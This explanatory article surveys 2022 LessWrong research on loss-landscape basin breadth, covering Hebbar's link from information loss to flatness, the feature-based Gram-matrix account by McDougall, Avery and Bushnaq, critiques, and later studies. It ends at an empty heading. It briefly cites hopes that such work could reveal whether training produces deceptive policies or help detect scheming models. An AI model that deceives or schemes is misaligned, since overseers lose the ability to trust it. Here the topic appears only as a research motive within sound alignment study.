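# Basin broadness and information loss: the 2022 LessWrong work on loss-landscape geometry

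## What is a loss basin, and why did alignment researchers care how broad it is?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples, and gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Plotting the loss as a height above the space of all parameter settings gives a landscape, and a basin is a low-lying region around a solution. A basin is broad, or flat, if the loss rises slowly as the parameters move away from the solution, and sharp if it rises fast.

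In 2022, two small groups in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, asked what makes a network's basin broad. They published on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Vivek Hebbar traced breadth to networks discarding information about their inputs, while Lucius Bushnaq and coauthors traced it to the number and size of the independent features a network computes. Both projects relied on two popular assumptions about training that, as of 2026, appear to hold under much more limited conditions than they appeared to in 2022.

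### A two-parameter example

Modern networks usually have more parameters than they need to fit their training data (they are overparameterised), so many parameter settings fit it perfectly. For example, with two parameters a and b, the loss (a − 1)² is zero whenever a = 1, whatever b is, so the solutions form a line. If the loss is instead (a − 1)² + b², the only solution is the point a = 1, b = 0.

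The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures this difference. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the landscape along its principal directions. They are 2 and 0 in the first case, and 2 and 2 in the second. The rank of the Hessian is the number of non-zero curvatures, so it is 1 for the line and 2 for the point. A lower rank means the parameters can move in more directions, at least a short way, without raising the loss.

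Free directions greatly increase the room a solution takes up. With b kept between −1 and 1, the settings with a loss below 0.01 fill a strip with an area of 0.4 around the line and a disc with an area of about 0.03 around the point. The strip is 13 times the size of the disc at this threshold, and 127 times its size when the threshold is lowered to 0.0001.

Rank doesn't fully determine how broad a basin is, though, because a nearly flat direction can widen it almost as much as a perfectly flat one. The loss (a − 1)² + 0.01b² has a single solution and a Hessian of rank 2, like the round bowl, but at the 0.01 threshold its basin has an area of about 0.31, close to that of the strip.

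### The alignment motive

Two networks can give the same outputs on every training example but different outputs on other inputs. One may have learned the rule its designers wanted, and the other a rule that matches it only on the training data. Since both fit the data, the inductive bias of the training process determines which one it produces. This bias is the tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Understanding it might let researchers predict what goals or algorithms a system would acquire.

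Hebbar worked on the problem under the researcher Evan Hubinger at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. Hebbar's *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (May 2022) argued that a higher-dimensional set of perfect solutions should, all else being equal, "drain a larger region of parameter space", so training should favour it. Hebbar conceded in a footnote that this effect was not at all dominant in very small networks. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah explained the motive for the work in a comment under the post. He wrote that if training does tend towards flatter basins, understanding flatness might reveal what kinds of policies it tends to find, "e.g. deceptive vs not". Shah thought some empirical evidence suggested that training has this tendency, but he had not found it conclusive and added that he did not follow the area closely.

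The other project began with modularity, the division of a system into parts that interact more within themselves than with one another. Bushnaq and colleagues, mentored by John Wentworth, wanted to know when training produces modularity, partly because they hoped an agent's goals might sit in a separable part that people could find and control. They studied basin breadth because they suspected that modular networks sit in broad basins. In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (August 2022), McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq gave an example of the question they ultimately wanted to answer for a given architecture, loss function and dataset: "What goals is my AGI [artificial general intelligence] going to develop". When a reader asked whether the work might bear on human values, Bushnaq replied that it was far from supporting concrete claims about what training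 selects for, let alone about "goals".

McDougall and colleagues gave two reasons for caring about breadth: gradient descent probably finds broad basins more easily than narrow ones, and networks in broad basins seem to generalise better to data they were not trained on. Either claim could be true without the other. The alignment motive depends mainly on the first, because explaining breadth helps predict what a system will learn only if breadth influences where training ends up.

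### Does training end up in broad basins?

One argument for the first premise is based on volume. A basin twice as wide in each of N directions has 2 to the power N times the volume, and N can be in the billions. Another argument is based on training dynamics. In a valley with curvature λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ exceeds 2, that distance grows with every step, so training cannot settle there. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, also adds noise that can push the parameters out of narrow basins. *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, published in 2021, quantified this effect and concluded that SGD favours flat minima exponentially more than sharp ones.

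Other experimenters kept seeing the reverse, with sharpness rising in many training runs until training was only just stable. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) addresses the contradiction using a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model is a stack of weight matrices with nothing nonlinear between them, and it learns a linear rule from noisy labels. Doubling one matrix and halving the next changes the curvature but not the function, so the best solutions include arbitrarily sharp ones.

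Earlier theory had shown that, for a small step size η, SGD behaves as if it were minimising the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. Among solutions with equal loss, it therefore drifts to the one whose gradients fluctuate least. This criterion is similar to flatness but not identical. Xu and colleagues measure sharpness as the sum of the curvatures, which adds up how sensitive each output is to the parameters and counts every output equally. The gradient fluctuation adds up the same sensitivities but weights each output by the noise in its labels. When the noise is equal across outputs, the two quantities are proportional and SGD reaches the flattest solution, but when it is unequal, SGD reaches a sharper one. In a deep network with two outputs whose noise levels are 1 and σ, the excess sharpness grows roughly in proportion to σ once σ is large.

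Xu and colleagues saw the same trend in nonlinear networks, including a transformer. In the linear model, the sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to gradient descent on the full dataset. Their result also weakens a common kind of evidence, which is whether sharpness rises or falls during training. If every run ends at the same sharpness, training will appear to favor sharp regions when a run starts flatter than that, and flat regions when it starts sharper.

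This is strong evidence against a built-in bias toward flatness, but it does not quite cover the case that the 2022 posts consider. The analysis applies to small step sizes and requires label noise that the network cannot fit. When a network fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero at every solution, so the extra term vanishes across the whole set of solutions and this mechanism favours none of them.

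Other work measures basin volume without modelling the training dynamics. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) started from a trained network, moved outwards in 500 random directions until the training loss passed a threshold, and converted the distances into a volume. For comparison, they produced solutions that training could have found but did not, by adding either wrongly labelled examples ("poisoning") or correctly labelled ones to the training set. A network that fits the larger set also fits the original. The solution that ordinary training found nearly always had the larger basin on standard image datasets, but sometimes did not on a spiral-classification task and on modular arithmetic, once the dataset was big enough. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins of one kind may add up to a large total volume, which is plausible but hard to check. Hebbar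 had already named the number of separate solution sets as the most important thing his own account neglected.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) showed that the simple random-direction method of estimating basin volume is very likely to give estimates millions of orders of magnitude too low, because a few long directions hold most of the volume and random sampling misses them. Fan and colleagues answer that the differences between their basins are larger than the errors. Scherlis and Belrose built a better estimator, though they do not know how close it comes to the truth. They estimate that the chance of drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model, from its starting distribution is one in 10 to the power 360 million. They too found that a poisoned image classifier occupied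 less volume than a clean one. They think the strongest form of the volume idea, that training samples solutions exactly as Bayesian inference would, is probably false, and they ask for more research before anyone confirms or rejects a weaker form. They also hope that such estimators will eventually help detect scheming in models, a use close to what Shah had in mind.

A stricter test uses no gradient descent. Researchers draw networks at random until one fits the data, then check whether it performs like a trained one, as it should if volume alone determines the outcome. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it did, on very simple tasks. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that the random networks did worse, and attributed the earlier result to initialisation and the scaling of the loss. Using methods from molecular dynamics, Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that the typical low-loss network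 often generalised as well as a trained one, or better.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that these groups had used very different amounts of data. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so that volume becomes a matter of counting. Even then there are far too many networks to list, so they ran a random walk through the weights that steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed to even out the visits gives an estimate of how many networks lie at each level. Their smallest network, on handwritten digits, reached these test accuracies (in per cent):

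| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |

With 30 images, training finds solutions far better than the typical one, so something other than volume must determine which solutions it finds. The gap narrows in most settings as the data grow. But for a deeper network on the same digits, the lead of full-batch gradient descent widened from 8.3 points to 12.6 between 300 and 600 images. Experiments with six hundred images and two-valued weights are also weak evidence about the networks people actually use.

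Solutions with equal test accuracy can still differ. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled by volume with networks trained by AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent, on modular arithmetic. After both had memorised some new noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW-trained ones fell to about 75%. The evidence so far suggests that breadth has some influence on where training ends, but that other factors do too.

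The evidence for large language models is more indirect. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that larger models are more robust to random changes to their parameters, but that the loss still rises sharply in the worst-case directions at every model size. This finding describes the solutions that training reached and does not compare them with those it did not reach.

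### Do broad basins generalise better?

The idea that flatter solutions generalize better goes back to work by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s. In a flat region, small errors in the parameters raise the loss only slightly, so fewer digits are enough to specify the solution. A shorter description means a simpler hypothesis, and simpler hypotheses tend to perform better on new data. Later, Nitish Keskar and colleagues found that small-batch training led to flatter solutions that generalized better than those from large-batch training.

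The correlation between flatness and generalisation has not held up in general. Raw sharpness is a doubtful measure because curvature depends on how the parameters are scaled. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes a replacement measure, cites one study that found no strong correlation across a range of modern architectures and another that proved the flattest models can fail to generalise.

The dataset experiments of Fan and colleagues provide a direct counterexample. A network trained on only 60 images of handwritten digits gets roughly two thirds of the test set right, while one trained on all 60,000 images gets about 98% right. The second network also fits the 60 images, so it is a solution in their loss landscape too, but it is the sharper of the two there. When the researchers held the data fixed and changed only the optimiser, flatter solutions did generalise better. Sharpness-aware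 minimisation, a method that looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, found larger basins and modestly improved test accuracy. The correlation between flatness and generalisation seems to hold among the solutions that optimisers ordinarily reach from one dataset, but not among all the solutions that fit it.

This is a problem for alignment if the behaviour designers want is one of the sharp solutions, because a bias towards broad basins makes that behaviour less likely to be learned until there is enough data to rule out the broader alternatives.

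Networks trained on modular arithmetic sometimes "grok", meaning that they fit the training data early but their accuracy on unseen problems jumps only much later. Fan and colleagues found that the basin shrank steadily over this period, so the network was sharper when it generalised than when it had only memorised the training data. But other researchers examined the inner workings of such networks and found that the final algorithm is simple and built on the cyclic structure of the problem. So flatness, which was meant to indicate simplicity, is a bad proxy for it in this case. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) proposes more generally that researchers should interpret sharpness through the complexity of the learned function and the model's inductive bias, and give up the idea that flatter is always better.

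## Does discarding information make a basin flat?

Hebbar argued that discarding information usually does make a basin flat. If a network stops distinguishing between some of its training inputs, those inputs impose overlapping constraints on its parameters, so the parameters can move in more directions without changing any output. The geometry behind this argument is standard and mostly sound, but the step from lost information to flatness is much weaker, and Hebbar had largely abandoned it within six months.

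### Counting the free directions

Take a network with N parameters, a single number as its output, and k training inputs, where k is smaller than N. Requiring a particular output on one input gives one equation, and the parameter settings that satisfy it usually form a surface with N − 1 dimensions. Each further input usually removes at most one more dimension, so the settings that give the required outputs on all k inputs usually form a set with at least N − k dimensions. Hebbar called such a set a behavior manifold, or a solution manifold if the outputs all match the labels. In an exceptional case with three parameters and two inputs, the two surfaces could be spheres that touch at a single point instead of crossing in a curve. Hebbar set such cases aside because they take up no volume in parameter space.

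An input removes no dimension if its equation follows from the others. In a comment under the post, Shah explained this with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input. If one training input is the sum of two others, its output is the sum of theirs, so fitting it adds no further constraint on the parameters.

In a nonlinear network the same reasoning works only near a given parameter setting, and it relies on behavioral gradients. The behavioral gradient for an input is the gradient of the network's output on that input with respect to the parameters, so it describes how the output responds to a small change in each one. Moving along a behavior manifold changes none of the k outputs, so the manifold must be perpendicular to all k gradients. Let G be the matrix with these gradients as its columns. They span a space of rank(G) dimensions, which leaves at most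 the remaining dimensions for the manifold:

dim(manifold) ≤ N − rank(G)

A manifold can therefore have more than N − k dimensions only if the gradients are linearly dependent, meaning at least one is a weighted sum of the others.

Hebbar then connected G to curvature. Write f(θ, xᵢ) for the output on input xᵢ with parameters θ, and yᵢ for the label. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors, differentiating it twice gives the Hessian:

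H = 2GGᵀ + 2 Σᵢ (f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇²f(θ, xᵢ)

When the network fits the data perfectly, every error in the second term is zero, so H = 2GGᵀ. This matrix has the same rank as G, so the landscape has N − rank(G) directions with zero curvature.

Hebbar's post stated that the ranks are equal at every local minimum, which is too broad. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) splits the Hessian of a general loss in the same way, and the second term can be nonzero wherever the fit is imperfect. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ and outputs θ², and the label is −1. The loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the behavioral gradient is zero but the loss has a curvature of 4.

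Other losses can break the equality too. Many classifiers compute a raw score for each class and then convert the scores to probabilities. If the scores are treated as the outputs, adding the same number to every score changes the outputs but not the loss, so the Hessian can have a lower rank than G. Hebbar suggested treating the probabilities as the outputs instead. A classifier's loss may also keep falling as the parameters grow, without ever reaching a minimum. Hebbar said the post had basically ignored this case and stuck to regression.

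### What happens when a layer merges inputs

Hebbar says a network discards the information distinguishing m inputs if some hidden layer gives all of them identical activations. The later layers then compute the same thing for each input, so the gradients for these inputs can differ only in the parameters of the earlier layers. Hebbar concluded that the m gradients must be linearly dependent if there are fewer than m of these earlier parameters.

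This is right if the merging layer has a bias (a constant added to each unit's input), but otherwise it is off by one. The differences between the gradients lie in a space with one dimension per earlier parameter, and the part the gradients share can add one more dimension. A bias makes up for the extra dimension because the gradients also share the same bias component.

Hebbar's summary post, *[Short version] Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, made the stronger claim that networks that discard enough information early on are guaranteed to lie on particularly high-dimensional manifolds. The inequality above cannot establish this, since it only gives an upper bound on the dimension, but a more direct argument nearly does. With the earlier parameters held fixed, the m merged inputs impose one condition on the later parameters instead of m. The later parameters alone therefore have more than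 N − k free dimensions whenever there are fewer than m − 1 earlier parameters. The only exceptions are edge cases like the touching spheres.

However, ordinary networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. Merged inputs produce the same output, so a network that merges them can fit the data only if they have the same label. The standard dataset of handwritten digits has about 6,000 training images of each digit. Even a first layer with 100 units has 78,500 parameters on these images, far more than the number of images it could merge together.

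Hebbar also pointed to a mechanism that doesn't depend on this count. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. When a unit's input is negative, small changes to its incoming weights don't change its output, so the gradient entries for those weights are zero too.

A tiny network illustrates both effects. Let f(x) = w₂·ReLU(w₁x + b), with training inputs 1, 2 and 3, and suppose the labels match the outputs in each case. When the unit is on, the gradient of f with respect to (w₁, b, w₂) is (w₂x, w₂, w₁x + b).

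| (w₁, b, w₂) | Hidden activations | Behavioral gradients | Rank of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1), (3, 1, 1) | 2 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | all zero | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1, 2, 3 | (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 2), (3, 1, 3) | 2 |

At (0, 1, 1) the unit gives all three inputs the same activation, and the gradients are linearly dependent, as Hebbar predicted. Switching the unit off, at (−1, 0, 1), removes every constraint. But at (1, 0, 1) the network keeps all the information about its input, and the rank is also 2. So a network can have a low rank without losing information, and in this example merging the inputs with the unit on doesn't lower the rank compared with keeping them apart.

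The rank at (1, 0, 1) is low partly because doubling w₁ and b while halving w₂ leaves the function unchanged. Every hidden ReLU unit allows this kind of rescaling, so the rank can never exceed N minus the number of hidden units, as Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) point out in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*.

A more important reason is that the network is linear across the three inputs, so its output on 2 is always the average of its outputs on 1 and 3. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) calls the rank of G the "batch functional dimension" and describes the general pattern. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a single linear rule in each. If each input consists of n numbers, then n + 1 well-placed training inputs in a region are usually enough to determine the rule there, and more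 inputs from that region don't increase the rank.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues work through a network like the one above, but with an output bias and with 0, 1 and 2 as its inputs. The rank is 3 when the hidden unit is on for two of the inputs. It is 2 when the unit is on for only one input and merges the other two, but also when the unit is on for all three and merges none.

In the comments, Hebbar asked for plausible ways to get a low rank without losing information. Applying one linear rule to many inputs is one, and it seems likely to be common. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* similarly objected that data points which add no constraint sound more like redundant data than lost information. A reply agreed that the label was "kinda sketchy".

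### Becker-Kahn's objections

The most detailed criticism came from Spencer Becker-Kahn, who had also worked under Hubinger at SERI MATS. Becker-Kahn pointed out that Hebbar's "key result" was the submersion theorem, a standard fact of differential geometry. The theorem states that if the k gradients are linearly independent, the nearby parameter settings with the same outputs form a smooth set of N − k dimensions. Hebbar, who had not known the theorem's name, replied that the result was only groundwork for the claim about information.

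A more serious problem is that the theorem gives no answer when the gradients are dependent, which is the case Hebbar cared about. Suppose there are two parameters, x and y, and one training input on which the output should be zero. One would expect the solutions to form a line. Here are three possible output functions, all of which have a zero gradient at the origin:

- If the output is x² + y², the only solution is the origin, so the solution set is smaller than expected.
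- If the output is x², the solutions form the line x = 0, as expected.
- If the output is zero everywhere, every setting is a solution.

So a drop in rank makes room for a larger solution set but doesn't guarantee one. (In the x² + y² case the loss still rises away from the origin, but only through higher-order terms that the Hessian misses.)

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues later partly answered this objection for ReLU networks. They proved that, for almost all parameter settings of a fully connected ReLU network, the nearby settings with the same outputs form a smooth set of exactly N − rank(G) dimensions. They also showed that the pattern of units that are on and off determines the rank almost everywhere. Rescalings that leave the function unchanged can change the curvature but not the rank.

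But "almost all" only means that the exceptions have zero volume. The set of perfect solutions generally has zero volume too, so training could end at the exceptions more often than their volume suggests.

Becker-Kahn also objected that training sets often have many more examples than the network has parameters, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Hebbar agreed and said the post should have stated from the start that it was about overparameterised networks. The inequality dim(manifold) ≤ N − rank(G) still holds with more data, but N − k is no longer a useful baseline.

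Another worry was that "information loss" might be little more than a new name for low rank, in which case Hebbar had not linked two phenomena. Becker-Kahn argued that if the network can't distinguish some inputs, then the definition already contains something very like a function that is constant in some directions. The worked example suggests otherwise, since the network at (1, 0, 1) has low rank and loses no information. But this also weakens Hebbar's theory, because one can't then infer lost information from a flat basin.

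Finally, Becker-Kahn noted that the mathematics used no significant facts about neural networks. It would apply to almost any smooth function of the parameters, so it would be surprising if the argument revealed much about deep learning. Hebbar agreed that this was true of the written part of the post, but said that the accompanying video contained the non-trivial claim, which was about how ReLU networks become degenerate.

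### Hebbar's experiments and later verdict

Hebbar also checked whether the dimension of a solution manifold predicts which solution training finds. In networks with about 20 parameters and 4 data points, it did not seem very predictive. Neither did the complexity of the circuit the network implemented, which Hebbar had originally expected to cause flatness directly.

An update reported that, in further experiments on very small datasets, training more overparameterised networks was less likely to find a solution whose Hessian had less than full rank. Hebbar guessed that larger networks have more of the less flat basins. Oliver Sourbut similarly suggested in the comments that the flattest basins may be too few to make up much of the total volume. Hebbar thought this was roughly right and noted that swapping neurons multiplies the number of separate manifolds.

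These were informal experiments on tiny networks, and Hebbar described the results only in words. But the low-rank solutions became rarer as the networks grew, which is bad for a theory meant to explain large networks. Generalisation nevertheless became more consistent across runs. Hebbar suspected a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, whose behavioral gradients barely change during training, and admitted to being "quite confused".

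Bona-Pellissier and colleagues did find that the rank of G typically fell during training on handwritten digits, but their explanation does not involve discarded information. They argue that low-rank regions of parameter space produce outputs on the edge of what the network can express. If the labels lie beyond that edge, the closest outputs the network can produce will often come from a low-rank region. This explanation applies only when the network cannot fit the labels exactly, so it doesn't cover the perfect solutions in Hebbar's argument.

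In November 2022 Hebbar replied to Becker-Kahn that the post had not held up well, and wondered whether publishing it so quickly had been a mistake. Hebbar no longer believed the precise claim was relevant to practical networks. An approximate version seemed salvageable, with something like a low determinant instead of low rank, but Hebbar doubted its value and now preferred other framings.

The determinant would be small when gradients are nearly dependent, even if the rank is full. Suppose two inputs have the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). The rank is 2, the same as for perpendicular gradients, but the curvatures are about 4 and 0.0001, so one direction is almost flat. The determinant of GᵀG, which is the product of its eigenvalues, is only 0.0001. This version would also cover the much more realistic case of networks that make their inputs hard to distinguish without merging them exactly.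 Bushnaq had already objected in a comment on the post that counting dimensions ignores such differences in width.

### Later work on flatness and compression

The later result closest to Hebbar's claim concerns neural collapse, in which a trained classifier's internal activations cluster tightly by class, approximately merging inputs with the same label. Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, proved that under classical assumptions neural collapse leads to relative flatness, a measure of flatness that accounts for the scale of the weights. But in their experiments, networks prevented from collapsing generalised as well as those encouraged to collapse, while networks pushed away from flat solutions generalised late. This suggests that a network can become flat without merging its inputs in this way.

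Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026, argue in the opposite direction, from flatness to compression. Like Xu and colleagues, they measure sharpness by the sum of the curvatures, which can separate solutions that have the same rank. In the three-parameter example, the sum is 40 at (0, 1, 1), where the network merges its inputs, and 62 at (1, 0, 1), where it doesn't. (The two networks fit different labels, so this is only suggestive.)

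Their argument starts from the first layer, which multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W. Since the rest of the network receives only the product, a small change to the input has the same effect as a suitable small change to the weights. A network whose output is insensitive to its weights must therefore also be fairly insensitive to its input. At a perfect fit, this gives

MLS ≤ ‖W‖ · √(average of 1/‖x‖²) · √S

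where S is the sharpness and MLS, the maximum local sensitivity, is the largest rate at which the output can change as the input moves, averaged over the training inputs. They derive a similar bound for the local volumetric ratio, which measures how much the network shrinks a small volume around each input.

These are only upper bounds, and they depend on the size of the weights as well as on sharpness, so a flatter network with larger weights could be more sensitive. In some experiments, sensitivity was negatively correlated with its bound. Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding up the sensitivity of the output to the inputs of every layer. This sum correlated positively with its bound in all their experiments, which covered 100 trained networks for each of several combinations of architecture and dataset.

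They also tracked an image classifier, VGG-11, during training. Higher learning rates and smaller batches led to flatter solutions and stronger compression. But in one setting, the volumes kept shrinking after the sharpness stopped falling, so something else must also have driven the compression. Among 181 pretrained vision transformers, flatter models were generally less sensitive, but only after adjusting for the scale of the weights and inputs, and a few model families were clear outliers.

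This is good evidence that flatness and insensitivity tend to go together, but it does little to support Hebbar's claim, which concerns a different kind of compression. Hebbar's information loss occurs when separate training inputs end up with identical activations, while Chen and colleagues measure the compression of small changes to a single input. A network could be insensitive to small changes in every training image and still give each image its own activations. It could also give two dissimilar images the same activations while remaining very sensitive to small changes in either.

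Chen and colleagues suggest that neural collapse might connect the two ideas if one treats images of the same class as small variations on an average image, but they leave this open. They also measured local dimensionality, which reflects how evenly the output responds to changes in different directions. This is the closest of their measures to Hebbar's counting of dimensions, and the only one that sharpness does not bound. It fell as the networks learned to fit the data, but then changed in ways that sharpness couldn't explain.

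## How do a network's features set the breadth of its basin?

McDougall and colleagues studied the same gradients as Hebbar but grouped them by parameter instead of by input. Each parameter then has a function that gives how fast the output on each input changes as that parameter changes. They called these functions features and argued that the number and size of the independent ones determine how broad a basin is. This is correct for small movements away from a perfect fit. They also hoped that a related set of features would be easy for people to understand, but this mostly failed when Bushnaq and others tested it on a language model.

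### From the loss to a Gram matrix

Let θ̂ be a parameter setting that fits every training example, and let δ be a small change to it. The loss near θ̂ is approximately

L(θ̂ + δ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian. There is no first-order term because the slope is zero at a minimum. If the loss is again the sum of squared errors, only products of first derivatives remain in H at a perfect fit. Writing gⱼ(x) for the derivative of the output on input x with respect to parameter j, the entries are

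Hⱼₖ = 2 Σₓ gⱼ(x) gₖ(x)

The sum is the inner product of the two functions: multiply their values on each training input and add up the results. Functions are orthogonal if their inner product is zero, and a function's inner product with itself is its squared size. The matrix M of all these inner products is the Gram matrix, so H = 2M. Substituting this into the expansion gives

L(θ̂ + δ) − L(θ̂) ≈ δᵀMδ = Σₓ (Σⱼ δⱼ gⱼ(x))²

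A small parameter change adds a weighted sum of features to the network's output, and the loss rises by the squared size of that sum. The parameters can move far without raising the loss much in any direction where the sum stays small on the training data.

The eigenvectors of M are directions in parameter space whose combined features are orthogonal. Bushnaq explained in a comment that an eigenvector (2, 0, −3) stands for twice the first feature minus three times the third. For an eigenvector of length one, the eigenvalue λ is the squared size of the combined feature. The loss stays below a threshold ε up to a distance of √(ε/λ), so doubling the size of the combined feature halves the width of the basin in that direction.

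An eigenvalue of zero means that the combined feature is zero on every training input. At least one of the original features is then a weighted sum of the others, so it is redundant and the landscape has a direction with no curvature. The number of these directions is N − rank(G), as in Hebbar's count, because a matrix has as many independent rows as independent columns. Unlike a rank count, the Gram matrix also gives the width in each direction.

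### A worked example

Consider the model f(x) = ax + bx², whose features are x and x², and suppose that some choice of a and b fits the labels exactly. The Gram matrix depends on which inputs are in the training set:

| Training inputs | Gram matrix (rows) | Eigenvalues | Shape of the basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | Endless trough |
| 0, 1, 2 | (5, 9), (9, 17) | 21.8 and 0.18 | Ellipse, 11 times as long as it is wide |
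| −1, 0, 1 | (2, 0), (0, 2) | 2 and 2 | Circle |

The functions x and x² have the same values on the inputs 0 and 1. If a and b are their coefficients, raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the outputs on those inputs, so the solutions form a line in parameter space.

Adding the input 2 makes the features x and x² linearly independent, but only barely. The combination 0.88x − 0.47x² equals 0, 0.41 and −0.12 on the three inputs, and the squares of these values add up to 0.18. With a loss threshold of 0.01, the basin extends 0.23 from the solution in its long direction and only 0.02 in its short one. The rank is now 2, so counting rank alone would give no free directions and miss this difference in width.

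When the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the features are orthogonal and equally large, and the basin is a circle with a radius of 0.07. Its area is about 0.016, the same as the ellipse's, because the area depends on the product of the eigenvalues, which is 4 in both cases. The ellipse's features are nearly redundant, which lengthens the basin, but they are also larger, which narrows it by just as much. The ellipse is still more than five times as sharp when sharpness is measured by the sum of the curvatures (44 against 8).

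McDougall and colleagues argued that features which depend on the same parts of the input are more likely to be redundant, so losing information about the input tends to broaden the basin. That tendency may be real, but x and x² depend on the same number and are still orthogonal on −1, 0 and 1.

### Objections to the derivation

Becker-Kahn, who had criticised Hebbar's post, also objected to this one. The first objection was that the calculation treats the network's output as a single number, while most networks have many outputs. Bushnaq agreed that this needed a footnote. For squared error, the problem is easy to fix by summing the inner products over all the outputs as well as all the inputs.

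Becker-Kahn's next point was that other losses might mix the outputs. In general, the part of the Hessian built from first derivatives is

Σₓ J(x)ᵀ A(x) J(x)

where J(x) holds the derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter, and A(x) holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. If A(x) has entries off its diagonal, the plain inner product of features no longer appears. Bushnaq asked whether any loss in practical use has such entries, and Becker-Kahn conceded that the issue mattered less than it had first seemed.

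Softmax cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, penalises low probability on the right answer. Its A(x) does have off-diagonal entries. Korbit and Zanon (2026), in *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy*, write the matrix as diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p holds the predicted probabilities, so the entry linking classes i and j is −pᵢpⱼ.

Becker-Kahn's concession still seems right, because these entries change the inner product but don't remove it. If a parameter change shifts the raw class scores by a vector v, then vᵀA(x)v is the variance of those shifts under the predicted probabilities. A feature that raises every score equally therefore has size zero, as it should. Features also count for less on inputs where the network is confident. With two classes, an input with predicted probabilities of 50/50 gets about 25 times the weight of one with 99/1.

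A more serious problem is that a classifier trained this way never fits definite labels perfectly, so the exact Hessian given by Korbit and Zanon keeps the error term that would vanish at a perfect fit. As the network grows more confident, the weights in A(x) shrink at about the same rate as the errors, so the Gram matrix need not become a better approximation.

Becker-Kahn's most important objection concerned the word "feature". McDougall and colleagues had illustrated their result with f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos(x), whose derivatives with respect to the parameters are 1, x and cos(x). These look like features only because the model is linear in its parameters. In general, the derivatives depend on the parameters too, and Becker-Kahn suspected that the post had simply defined a feature as a derivative.

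Bushnaq replied that he used "feature" as interpretability researchers such as Chris Olah do, to mean a function from the input to the activation of a neuron or a combination of neurons. He argued that, for very small parameter changes, a deep network behaves like one linear layer. If many layers together approximate cos(x) for the final layer to use, cos(x) appears among the derivatives.

In the final layer, the derivative of the output with respect to a weight is exactly the activation that the weight multiplies. In earlier layers, that activation is also multiplied by the output's sensitivity to the neuron the weight feeds into. In the one-unit network w₂·ReLU(w₁x + b), for example, only the derivative with respect to w₂ is the hidden unit's activation. When the unit is active, the derivatives with respect to w₁ and b are w₂x and w₂, which are the unit's inputs, x and 1, multiplied by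 w₂.

A layer with 100 neurons feeding another 100 has 10,000 such products, and an eigenvector of the Hessian can mix them with products from other layers. There is no obvious reason to expect this mixture to be interpretable. Bushnaq acknowledged this gap, writing that the derivation was only "a suggestive hint" that this inner product was the right way to define independent features.

### An orthogonal basis for each layer

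McDougall and colleagues proposed treating each layer separately to get closer to the usual meaning of "feature". For each layer, one would record the activations of its neurons across the training data, compute the Gram matrix of those activations, and use the matrix's eigenvectors as new axes. One could then rewrite the weights between layers in terms of these axes.

They hoped this would solve the problem of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. In the new basis, signals from different units could no longer cancel out, and each connection might show how much the network relies on a feature. They planned an experiment to check whether "polysemantic neurons mostly disappear and every orthogonalised feature means one, understandable thing".

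A simple case shows why this was unlikely to work. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the functions x and x² are orthogonal and equally large. But so are (x + x²)/√2 and (x − x²)/√2, and the Gram matrix gives no reason to prefer either pair. Orthogonality removes redundancy, but another criterion is needed to determine which of the many orthogonal sets is meaningful.

### The Local Interaction Basis

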